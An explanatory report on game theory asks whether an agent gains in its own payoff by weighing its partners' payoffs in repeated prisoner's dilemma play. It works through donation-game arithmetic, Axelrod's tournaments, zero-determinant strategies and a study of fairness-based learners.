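# Whether a self-interested agent earns more over repeated interactions by considering its partners' payoffs

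## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents choose. In its models, each agent has an objective, which is a rule for ranking outcomes. In the simplest models, the objective is the agent's own payoff, meaning the points, money, reward or offspring it receives. Economists, biologists and computer scientists also study agents whose objective includes what others receive. Much of that work is about whether this concern for others helps the group. This report is about whether it can help the agent who has it, counting only that agent's own payoff.

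A self-interested agent here is one whose success is measured by its cumulative payoff, the sum of its own payoffs over all rounds and all partners. This definition leaves open what the agent tries to maximise when it acts. For example, a shopkeeper who likes her customers may earn more over the years than one who cares only about money. The word "selfish" also needs defining, because in a loose sense every agent that pursues any preference is selfish, as Sobel (2005) observes in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of economic models of concern for others. He reserves the term for preferences that do not depend directly on what other people consume.

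### The donation game

Two players each decide whether to help the other, without knowing the other's choice. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b. "Cooperate" means helping and "defect" means not helping. If b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
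| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual letters for the four payoffs. T is the temptation, for a player who defects alone (here 3). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P is the punishment for mutual defection (0), and S is the sucker's payoff, for a player who cooperates alone (−1). A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. Many writers add that R must be at least half of T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that condition, since R is 2 and half of T + S is 1.

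A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so it dominates cooperating. In a review of research on cooperation, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) note that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players then get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

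Suppose that one of the players starts to care about the other and therefore helps. Her total falls by 1. Her partner does not know that she has changed, so the partner's choice stays the same. More generally, if the partner's behaviour is fixed, no objective can earn an agent more than maximising its own payoff. Caring about the partner can therefore increase an agent's earnings only if it changes what someone else does. Sobel reaches the same conclusion from formal models of evolution, finding that a changed preference raises an individual's fitness only to the extent that it changes the behaviour of others.

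Repeated play differs from one-shot play in that the players meet again, and each can base its next move on the other's earlier ones. The continuation probability w is the chance of another round after the present one; at w = 0.9 a pair plays ten rounds on average. If the players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because it is a one-shot game. Nothing done in the round before can then affect the last, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on a known last round, so it does not apply when the players do not know when the game will end. Axelrod (2000), the political scientist whose computer tournaments made the repeated game famous, calls the prospect of further rounds the "shadow of the future". He holds that it can support cooperation even among egoists if another round is likely enough, a condition the tournament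 models make precise.

### Information, by-product and weight

An agent can consider its partner's payoff without caring about it, most obviously to predict what the partner will do. In the donation game, a player doesn't need this prediction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument for defecting requires her to know only her own payoffs. A small change makes the partner's payoffs relevant. Suppose Rose would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him, but would still rather defect against a defector. Her best move now depends on Bill's. She sees from his payoffs that defection dominates for him, so she expects him to defect and defects herself. She uses his payoffs only to predict his move.

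A partner may also do well as a by-product of a strategy that ignores its payoffs. Tit for Tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. An agent following it needs to know its partner's moves, but not that its help is worth 3 to the partner. Two such agents still receive 2 each in every round. In simulations reported in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), a thousand learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each adjusting its strategy only to raise its own payoff, and the whole population learned to cooperate. Outcomes were still excellent when learners followed a crude rule of keeping a change only if it improved their own payoff. Generous-looking behaviour and even high payoffs for everyone are therefore weak evidence that any agent cares about its partners'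 payoffs.

Concern in the strict sense is a weight in the objective. The agent maximises

own payoff + α × partner's payoff.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with a positive α cares about its partner's payoff, and one with a negative α is spiteful, meaning it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's. In the donation game, cooperating changes the value of this objective by −1 + 3α, so the agent cooperates, even in one-shot play, whenever α exceeds 1/3, or c/b in general. Take α = 1/2. If the partner cooperates, the agent values mutual cooperation at 2 + 1 = 3 and exploitation at 3 − 1/2 = 2.5. If the partner defects, it values helping at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and not helping at 0. Cooperation is therefore dominant. But an agent that helps a defector still receives a payoff of −1, because the 0.5 only describes how it ranks the outcomes.

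### The same weight in other notations

Many authors prefer to divide a fixed amount of attention between the two players:

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff.

Dividing through by 1 − β leaves every choice unchanged and gives α = β/(1 − β), or equivalently β = α/(1 + α). So α = 1/3 corresponds to β = 1/4, and α = 1, which weights both players' payoffs equally, corresponds to β = 1/2.

Other papers put the weight on everyone's total payoff, including the agent's. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a fraction of that total to each player's payoff and looks for the smallest fraction at which the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. For a two-player prisoner's dilemma of this kind, that fraction is c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example. This is equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on the partner's payoff, because own payoff plus half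 the total equals 1.5 times own payoff plus 0.5 times the partner's, and 0.5/1.5 is 1/3. The paper also proves the conversions between the forms in general.

| Objective | Weight needed for cooperation (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|
| own + α × partner's | 1/3 |
| (1 − β) × own + β × partner's | 1/4 |
| own + fraction × total of both | 1/2 |

Notation still varies between papers, so a weight of 0.3 in one may describe a quite different agent from a weight of 0.3 in another. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), for example, uses (1 − α) times own payoff plus α times the total. Because the total already includes the agent's own payoff, this reduces, for two players, to own payoff plus α times the partner's, even though it looks like the share form.

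The number 1/4 also appears when players don't care about each other's payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies players who sign a binding contract to hand over part of what they earn. Its prisoner's dilemma is the running example with one point added to every payoff, which changes no incentive. Cooperation becomes dominant once each player keeps less than three quarters of its own reward. The calculation is the same as for β = 1/4, but these players give up part of their reward, whereas an agent with a β of 1/4 keeps everything it earns and wants the other to do well.

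### Instrumental and intrinsic reciprocity

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and meanness with meanness. Sobel distinguishes instrumental reciprocity, in which a selfish agent returns a kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or to earn a useful reputation, from intrinsic reciprocity, which is part of the agent's preferences. In the intrinsic case, perceived kindness raises the weight the agent puts on the other's payoff, and perceived unkindness lowers it, possibly below zero. The agent will then give up some of its own payoff to act on that weight.

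His example is an unkind one. Paul, an executive with more than ten years at a company, loses his job when business turns bad. On his last day he destroys vital documents, and he keeps sabotaging the company's files for six months until he is caught. While Paul still had the job, threatening sabotage might have helped him by making his boss, Marsha, more reluctant to fire him. Sabotaging the company after he is fired gains him nothing unless a third party, such as a future employer, will reward him for it. If his motive is instrumental, he should sabotage less the older he is, because he has less future to influence, and he should want people to know he did it. If his motive is intrinsic, his age should not matter, he has no need to publicize what he did, and he should be less inclined to sabotage if he thinks Marsha had no choice.

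The corresponding example of kindness is an employee who does not slack off as retirement approaches. Future rewards could explain this behavior, but Sobel thinks that explanation is awkward.

Concern for a partner's payoff can likewise be instrumental or genuine. Instrumental concern lasts only as long as it raises the agent's own cumulative payoff, while genuine concern persists even when it brings the agent nothing. Economists class genuine concern as a social preference. *Why social preferences matter* defines a person with such preferences as one who cares about the resources going to certain "reference agents" as well as to herself. Depending on the situation, these may be relatives, colleagues, neighbours or trading partners. The concern may be constant, like a fixed α, or rise and fall with the partner's conduct, as in intrinsic reciprocity.

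Selfish and unselfish motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour. A theorist can explain almost any single observation with either, and in Sobel's words, "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." The main theoretical support for selfish explanations is the folk theorem of repeated games. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can arise in equilibrium between selfish players. Sobel calls this the logic of instrumental reciprocity. It is a weak basis for prediction because it is consistent with a great deal of both kindness and nastiness. Experiments can help narrow down the explanations. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), for example, found that the sacrifices subjects made in a repeated game broadly fitted selfish, forward-looking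 play, though past kindness had a subtler influence.

### Why an agent has the objective it has

Paul may wreck the files because he is furious. The human capacity for such fury may have a different explanation. If fired workers retaliate, bosses hesitate to fire them or offer them better terms for leaving, so a worker known to be capable of retaliating does better on average. The first explanation is about why an agent acts as it does, and the second is about why it came to have the objective it acts on. Both can be true, because a concern can be genuine at the level of action, meaning the agent will make a sacrifice and get nothing back, and instrumental at the level of origin, meaning the agent has this objective because agents with it earn more.

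An agent might choose its own objective, a designer might write one into a machine, or learning or evolution might favour one over another. According to Sobel, economists study the evolutionary case by starting with a game with material payoffs and letting players replace their own payoff with, for example, a weighted average of their own and their opponent's. They then find the equilibrium of the altered game and the material payoffs players receive in it. Objectives that earn higher material payoffs become more common.

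In a one-shot donation game, two concerned agents (those with α = 1/2) cooperate and receive 2 each. When a concerned agent meets a selfish one, the concerned agent receives −1 and the selfish agent receives 3. Two selfish agents receive nothing. These payoffs match the original table, so the choice between objectives is itself a prisoner's dilemma in which selfishness dominates.

Results about whole populations therefore need careful reading. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* notes that two players with the same strategy can do no better than to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is α = 1. This is true only because they share a strategy. A designer who gives every agent this objective can collect 2 a round instead of 0, but one who gives it to a single agent among selfish strangers gets −1. Willis and colleagues make a related criticism of reward shaping, which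 adds terms to a learning program's reward to make it more cooperative. The added terms often work, but independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt them.

The conclusion changes if partners can respond to the agent's objective itself. Sobel reports that in many games a player gains by having unselfish preferences if its opponents know about them. If they cannot tell, a selfish player who looks unselfish does at least as well, and in the models he surveys, evolution then leads back to the outcomes that selfish players would have reached. Visibility is therefore important, meaning the degree to which partners can tell, before they act, how much weight an agent puts on their payoffs.

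### The comparison with selfish foresight

The test in each case is whether an agent that gives weight to its partners' payoffs earns more than a selfish agent that plans ahead. The selfish agent predicts how its partners will respond and maximises its own future payoff, giving no weight to what they receive. An agent that takes the best payoff in each round without considering later rounds is too weak a comparison, because it does badly in many repeated games and almost any other strategy will beat it.

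Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the donation game and knows the number of rounds in advance. Its partner follows one of three fixed rules. The agent's own total payoffs are as follows:

| Partner's rule | Short-sighted selfishness | Selfish foresight | Fixed concern (α = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last move, starting with cooperation | 3 | 21 | 20 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −10 |
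| Sees the agent's α and cooperates only if it exceeds 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Against the copying partner, a far-sighted selfish agent earns the most, because it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when the partner can no longer retaliate. An agent with a fixed concern for its partner's payoff earns less than that, but far more than a short-sighted selfish agent, so concern would look like a success if these last two were the only agents compared. Against the permanent defector, fixed concern lowers the agent's earnings because the partner never cooperates in return.

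Concern has an advantage over foresight only when the partner can see α. A selfish agent gains nothing by predicting that partner's moves perfectly, because the partner responds to what the agent wants rather than what it does. A farsighted agent would therefore rewrite its own objective for selfish reasons if it could, and from then on it would really care about the partner's payoff. If it changed back for the last round, the partner would see the change and defect, and the agent would finish with 18 instead of 20.

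## A tournament scored by total payoff across partners

### The threshold for selfish cooperation

In the ten-round example, the far-sighted selfish agent helped its copying partner for nine rounds because the partner returned the help. When nobody knows how many rounds there will be, whether helping increases the agent's total payoff depends on w, the chance of another round. This is easiest to calculate when the partner cooperates until the agent defects once and then never cooperates again, a strategy game theorists call Grim.

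An agent that always cooperates with this partner receives b − c in the present round, the same again in the next round if it happens (probability w), the same in the round after that (probability w²), and so on. Its expected total is

(b − c) × (1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

An agent that defects receives b now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

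With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for w is 1/3. At w = 0.9, cooperating earns 20 and defecting earns 3. At w = 0.2, cooperating earns 2.5, so a selfish agent should defect, even though this ends the relationship.

The threshold c/b is also the weight α above which cooperation is dominant in one-shot play, for a similar reason. An agent that cares about its partner gives up c and values the partner's gain at αb. A selfish agent facing Tit for Tat gives up c and gets b back if there is a next round, which is worth wb on average. A high enough chance of meeting again can therefore lead a selfish agent to cooperate, as enough concern for its partner would.

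The folk theorem extends this result to many other outcomes. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that it allows uncooperative outcomes as well as cooperative ones, since an equilibrium in this game need not give either player more than the payoff of mutual defection. Permanent defection is one of the equilibria. If a partner always defects, each act of help lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back, even at w = 0.99. So cooperation between selfish agents is possible when w is above 1/3, but not guaranteed.

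Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, make the choice of equilibria concrete for strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, in games that go on indefinitely. Let p be the probability of helping after the partner has helped, and q the probability of helping after it has defected. Applied to the running example, their theorem gives three kinds of equilibrium between two players with the same strategy:

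- Both always cooperate, if p = 1 and q is at most 2/3.
- Both always defect, if q = 0 and p is at most 1/3.
- Each is indifferent between helping and defecting, if p − q is exactly 1/3, because the extra help that cooperation brings back is then worth exactly what it costs.

### Axelrod's tournaments

An agent playing against strangers doesn't know whether they follow one of these strategies or another one, so the analysis above doesn't determine how it should play. Axelrod approached this problem by experiment. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to play it repeatedly, and 14 entered. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the program with the most points over all its pairings won.

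*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Two programs that always cooperate would each get 600 points from a pairing, and two that always defect would each get 200. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504. The runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276.

Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. The entrants knew what had won the first time but not how long the games would be. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being "nice" (never defecting first), retaliating at once, forgiving as soon as the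 partner cooperated again, and being easy for the partner to understand. He also advised players not to be envious, meaning they should not try to earn more than their partner.

Tit for Tat cannot earn more than its partner. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it never exploits its partner more often than its partner has exploited it. It can lose by at most one exploitation, which is 5 points with Axelrod's payoffs and 4 in the donation game. In the first tournament it didn't outscore a single opponent, and it would have come last if Axelrod had counted pairwise wins. The program with the most pairwise wins, 12, came eleventh on points.

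A small tournament shows how a strategy can lose or draw every pairing and still have the highest total. Two Tit for Tat players and two unconditional defectors play the donation game, ten rounds with each of the others. The Tit for Tat players earn 20 each from their pairing. When Tit for Tat meets a defector, it loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping, while the defector gains 3. The two defectors earn nothing from each other.

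| Field | Each Tit for Tat player's total | Each defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| Two Tit for Tat, two defectors | 20 − 1 − 1 = 18 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| One Tit for Tat, three defectors | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |

In the second field, the lone Tit for Tat player would have done better by defecting too, since four defectors would each have ended with 0. More generally, an agent with k Tit for Tat partners and m defecting partners earns 20k − m by playing Tit for Tat and 3k by always defecting. Tit for Tat earns more when m is less than 17k, so the gain from one Tit for Tat partner outweighs the losses to as many as 16 defectors.

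### How far the result depends on the rules

Rapoport and colleagues doubt that Axelrod's result generalises. They point out that most competitions count wins rather than points, and that in Axelrod's data, ranking by wins has almost no correlation with ranking by points. This objection matters little here, because a self-interested agent's success is its cumulative payoff. Their objections about the field of entrants and the tournament format matter more.

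The eight highest-placed programs were all nice in Axelrod's sense and scored about 600 with one another. Their ranking depended mainly on their scores against two less cooperative entries, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit for Tat scored 597 against one of these, Downing, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Tit for Tat might not have won with a different set of entries.

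Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the programs that had originally placed second and sixth won 30% and 25%. Each of those two had scored 600 in its match with Tit for Tat, which scored 595. A program would get exactly that result by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. It would score 594 + 5 + 1 = 600, and Tit for Tat would score 594 + 0 + 1 = 595. This selfish use of a known ending adds only a few points per partner, but those points decide a final between programs that otherwise cooperate.

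The size of the payoffs also matters. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that Tit for Tat might not win if T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, because one defection by its partner would cancel the gains from a long run of mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperating with a Grim partner is 199/201, or about 0.99, compared with 1/3 in the running example.

### Strategies that fix a relation between the two payoffs

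In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies they called zero-determinant, which challenged Axelrod's advice against envy. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs. The partner's behaviour determines only where on that line the payoffs fall.

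Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of helping, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An extortionate strategy chooses them so that the agent's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's. In the donation game mutual defection pays 0, so an agent that wants twice what its partner gets enforces

agent's payoff = 2 × partner's payoff.

When b = 3 and c = 1, for example, the agent can do this by helping with probability 0.8 after both helped, 0.3 after only the agent helped, 0.5 after only the partner helped, and 0 after neither did. If the partner always helps, the agent helps in five rounds out of seven on average. It then averages 2.29 a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the partner averages 1.14. The partner can't do better by defecting more, because anything that lowers the agent's payoff also lowers its own. A selfish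 partner that learns from experience should therefore learn to always help.

A generous strategy measures from mutual cooperation instead, which pays 2. If cooperation is incomplete, the agent takes the larger share of the loss:

2 − agent's payoff = 2 × (2 − partner's payoff).

The probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, in the same order, enforce this relation. Tit for Tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, and it enforces equality between the two payoffs. The table gives the long-run average payoffs per round that follow from these relations, with the agent's payoff first.

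| Partner | Extortionate agent | Generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2.29, 1.14 | 2, 2 |
| Tit for Tat | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Always defects | 0, 0 | −0.29, 0.86 |
| Same strategy as the agent | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Over these four partners, the generous agent collects 5.71 per round and the extortionate agent 2.29, even though the generous agent never earns more than its partner and the extortionate agent never earns less. Extortion fails against Tit for Tat because Tit for Tat keeps the two payoffs equal while the extortioner keeps its own at twice its partner's, and both conditions hold only when both players earn zero. Two extortioners earn zero for the same reason. Extortioners face a further problem with human partners, many of whom refuse to give in even when refusing costs them money.

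Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered zero-determinant strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, and *The Art of War* reports that some of them scored very well. Knight and colleagues later added all of Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to the field of Axelrod's second tournament. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, with 2.834 points a round. Generous Tit for Tat, which sometimes helps a partner that has just defected, came third, and Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

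### Partners and rivals

The contrast between extortion and generosity extends to most well-known strategies for the repeated game. A "partner" strategy earns the mutual-cooperation payoff with a copy of itself and never lets an opponent get more than that payoff by exploiting it. Tit for Tat, Grim and Generous Tit for Tat are partner strategies when another round is likely enough. A "rival" strategy, such as unconditional defection or extortion, guarantees that the agent earns at least as much as its opponent.

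No strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the game has a finite expected length. A rival can never be the first to help, because its opponent might defect in that round and the rival might never make up the difference. A partner must help first, or two copies of it would not get the full benefit of cooperation. The first round stops mattering only if the game goes on forever and later rounds count as much as early ones. Tit for Tat is then both a partner and a rival. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search which found that, under these conditions, a tiny fraction of the strategies that remember three rounds are also both partners and rivals.

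Whether partner or rival strategies succeed depends on how long relationships last and how large the population is. In simulated populations where successful strategies spread by imitation, partners do well when the population is large, the benefit of cooperation is high and errors are rare. Rivals do well in short games, where one exploitation is a large part of the total payoff, and in small populations, where harming one other agent noticeably improves an agent's relative position. Suppose a population has only two agents, one playing Tit for Tat and the other always defecting. After ten rounds the defector has 3 and the Tit for Tat player has −1, so an onlooker who imitates whoever is ahead will copy the defector, even though two Tit for Tat players would have earned 20 each.

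A self-interested agent need not care about its relative position. It should act as a rival only if that increases its own total, for example when there are few rounds or when its partners give in to pressure.

### Larger tournaments

Knight and colleagues re-ran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of the original entries. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile. When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies, Tit for Tat usually still came first.

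However, it played in a favourable field. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, partly because many entrants had designed them with Tit for Tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Most of the leading strategies had been trained by computer rather than designed by people. They cooperated with strong opponents and appeared to exploit weak ones.

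Errors also hurt Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they alternate defections until another mistake breaks the cycle. In the donation game, each then averages 1 a round instead of 2. Some generosity, such as occasionally helping after a defection, can restore cooperation. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program, which has ways of escaping such cycles, finished ahead of Tit for Tat.

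Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, varying game length and error rate. No strategy did well in all conditions. The researchers kept Axelrod's advice to reciprocate, and to be nice when games are long or free of errors, but dropped his warnings against cleverness and envy. The winning strategies were "a little bit envious" and usually cooperated about as often as the average player in the same tournament. Most zero-determinant strategies ranked poorly. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest this is because these strategies try to exploit everyone and cannot return to cooperation with a strong opponent.

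In the same results, strategies with no concern for their partners' payoffs did well. Ten of the top 15 strategies in fixed-length tournaments were ones that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had trained to do well against more than 170 opponents, in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two others in the top 15 were given the number of rounds and defected in the last two.

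Concern for particular partners can also distort a tournament. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament that allowed multiple entries from one participant. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and cooperated to raise the score of one of them. Three of the programs took the top places. This arrangement benefits the programs that receive the help, so it gives a single self-interested agent no reason to help.

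### Why no strategy is unbeatable

García and van Veelen show that there is no best strategy, however sophisticated the strategies are. A population can leave any equilibrium of the repeated game, starting with the arrival of a new strategy that does exactly as well as the existing one.

In a large population of Tit for Tat players with w = 0.9, an agent that always helps earns 20 from each partner, as everyone else does, so such agents can become more common by chance. An unconditional defector earns 3 from a Tit for Tat player but 30 from an agent that always helps. If a fraction x of the population always helps, a rare defector averages 30x + 3(1 − x), which exceeds 20 once x is above 63%. Defectors then spread, although they could not have invaded the original population.

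Populations can also escape defection, so they move back and forth between cooperation and defection. Agents that help everyone endanger the others, even though they never exploit anyone, because they provide the payoffs that let defectors spread.

### Whether Tit for Tat considers anyone's payoff

One objection to using these tournaments as evidence about concern for a partner's payoff is that Tit for Tat ignores what its partner earns. In the second tournament, every program received the partner's last move and both players' cumulative scores, among other information. Tit for Tat's surviving code returns the partner's last move and never uses the scores.

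The objection is correct, and it limits what the tournaments can show. They are evidence that an agent can earn the most in total while letting its partners earn as much as it does or slightly more, which counts against a negative weight on the partner's payoff, at least in cooperative fields. An agent with α = −1 tries to maximise the difference between its payoff and its partner's, so it always defects in the donation game. No partner outscores it, but in the field with two Tit for Tat players it earns 6 points instead of 18.

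The tournaments do not show that giving partners' payoffs a positive weight raises an agent's own total. An agent with a fixed α of 1/2 helps everyone in every round. If it replaces one of the two Tit for Tat players in the four-agent field, it earns 20 from the remaining Tit for Tat player and loses 10 to each defector, for a total of 0. The defectors now get 33 each and win the tournament, while the Tit for Tat player still gets 18. The fixed weight leaves the agent 18 points worse off than if it had played Tit for Tat, and the defectors gain even though they never help it.

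Concern that depends on the partner's conduct does much better. An agent could start with α = 1/2, keep that weight while its partner helps, and drop it to 0 after a defection. It never plans ahead, and does what it prefers in each round. It helps whenever α exceeds 1/3, so it makes the same moves as Tit for Tat and also earns 18. This agent has the intrinsic reciprocity that Sobel describes, while Tit for Tat's code has no preferences, but a tournament that records only moves and points would have identical records for both.

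Selfish foresight does better than either if the agent knows its partners' rules and the number of rounds. The agent never helps the two defectors and earns the same 21 from the Tit for Tat player as in the earlier ten-round example. If it has to find out who the defectors are by helping each of them once, it gets 19. If nobody knows which round is the last, the agent can't save a defection for the end, so selfish foresight leads to the same steady cooperation with a Tit for Tat partner as conditional concern.

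## A learner that pursues joint payoff and fairness against a selfish learner

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed fixed strategies, but many agents and their partners change strategy with experience. An agent's objective determines which changes it accepts, and those changes affect what its partner learns. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared a learner that considers only its own payoff with one that considers both players' payoffs. Against a selfish partner, the learner that considered both payoffs usually ended up earning far more.

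### The two learning rules

Like the extortionate and generous strategies described earlier, the players' strategies are memory-one, meaning they respond only to the previous round. Each consists of five probabilities of helping, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

In the main simulations, b = 2 and c = 1, so cooperation is harder to reach than in the running example. The continuation probability is 0.999, so a repeated game lasts 1,000 rounds on average. All payoffs below are averages per round. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection.

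Both players start with random strategies. At each learning step, one of them considers a nearby strategy, in which no probability differs from its current value by more than 0.1. It compares how the old and new strategies would do against its partner's current strategy, and switches if the new one is better. This local search requires little knowledge, because the learner only has to tell whether a change would be an improvement, not how large the improvement would be.

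The two rules differ in what counts as an improvement. A selfish learner accepts a new strategy only if the strategy raises the learner's own payoff. It is far-sighted in that it counts every round of a long game, but it treats its partner's strategy as fixed even though the partner is also learning.

McAvoy and colleagues call the rival rule "fairness-mediated team learning". An agent that follows it, a "team learner" for short, sometimes accepts a new strategy only if it raises the sum of the two payoffs, and sometimes only if it shrinks the difference between them. If the current difference is d, the team learner pursues the sum with probability

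exp(−d²/2σ²),

and otherwise pursues fairness. The number σ sets how much inequality the agent tolerates. In the donation game σ is 0.1, which gives these probabilities:

| Difference between the payoffs | Chance of pursuing the sum | Chance of pursuing fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 99% |

A team learner therefore has no fixed α. Maximising the sum corresponds to α = 1. An agent that is behind its partner and wants to close the gap acts as if α were −1, because a fall in its partner's payoff narrows the gap as much as an equal rise in its own. An agent that is ahead will give up some of its own payoff to let its partner catch up.

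### How a selfish partner learns to cooperate

Only about 6% of 100,000 runs between two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When a team learner replaced one of the two, more than 99% of runs reached the best joint outcome. McAvoy and colleagues also started some runs with both players always defecting. Pairs with one team learner almost always escaped mutual defection, but two selfish learners never did, because helping a player who always defects only lowers the helper's own payoff.

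The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), describes one of these escapes step by step. The table shows a simplified version, with probabilities chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The team learner here responds only to its partner's last move.

| Stage | Team learner helps after help / after defection | Partner | Team learner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
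|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both defect | 0 / 0 | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Team learner raises the sum | 0.6 / 0.2 | Defects | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3. Team learner reduces the gap | 0.6 / 0.05 | Defects | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4. Partner learns to help | 0.6 / 0.05 | Helps | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 5. Team learner closes the gap | 1 / 0.05 | Helps | 1 | 1 |

At stage 1 the payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to increase their sum. Each time it helps, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2, so it accepts strategies that help occasionally, which a selfish learner would reject. A new strategy can change several probabilities at once. Because the partner never helps at this stage, the team learner's chance of helping after the partner has helped can drift upwards without affecting either payoff.

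By stage 2 the partner is well ahead, so the team learner turns to fairness. It can reduce the gap only by helping a defector less, which widens the difference between its response to help and its response to defection from 0.4 to 0.55. As before, the partner gains from helping once this difference exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here. At stage 3, the partner loses 1 and gets back 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 each time it helps, so a selfish partner gradually helps more until it always helps.

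The team learner is now ahead, earning 1.4 to its partner's 0.2. A selfish learner in its place would help less, and the partner would then go back to defecting. The team learner helps more, which narrows the gap between their payoffs and raises the total, and the pair settles at 1 each. In the simulations this takes many small steps, some of them backwards.

This works even if the partner knows nothing about the team learner's objective. The partner responds to the payoffs that the team learner's strategy offers it, as it would respond to Tit for Tat. In all the examples McAvoy and colleagues studied, two selfish players could also have sustained the final payoffs in equilibrium. The concern for joint payoff and fairness makes learners more likely to reach those payoffs, because it leads the agent to accept temporary losses. A selfish learner would reject those losses because it evaluates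 each change as if its partner's strategy were fixed.

### How long the return takes

The team learner's early sacrifices benefit it only if the relationship lasts. McAvoy and colleagues measured the average payoff per round that each learning rule earned against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They then modelled a population in which the rule with the higher average payoff becomes more common.

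With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning does better against both kinds of partner, even though two team learners earn more than two selfish learners, so the choice between the rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the best rule is whichever one the partner uses. With more than about 60 steps, team learning does better against both kinds of partner, so an agent gains from being the only team learner among selfish ones, and even a small minority of team learners can take over the population.

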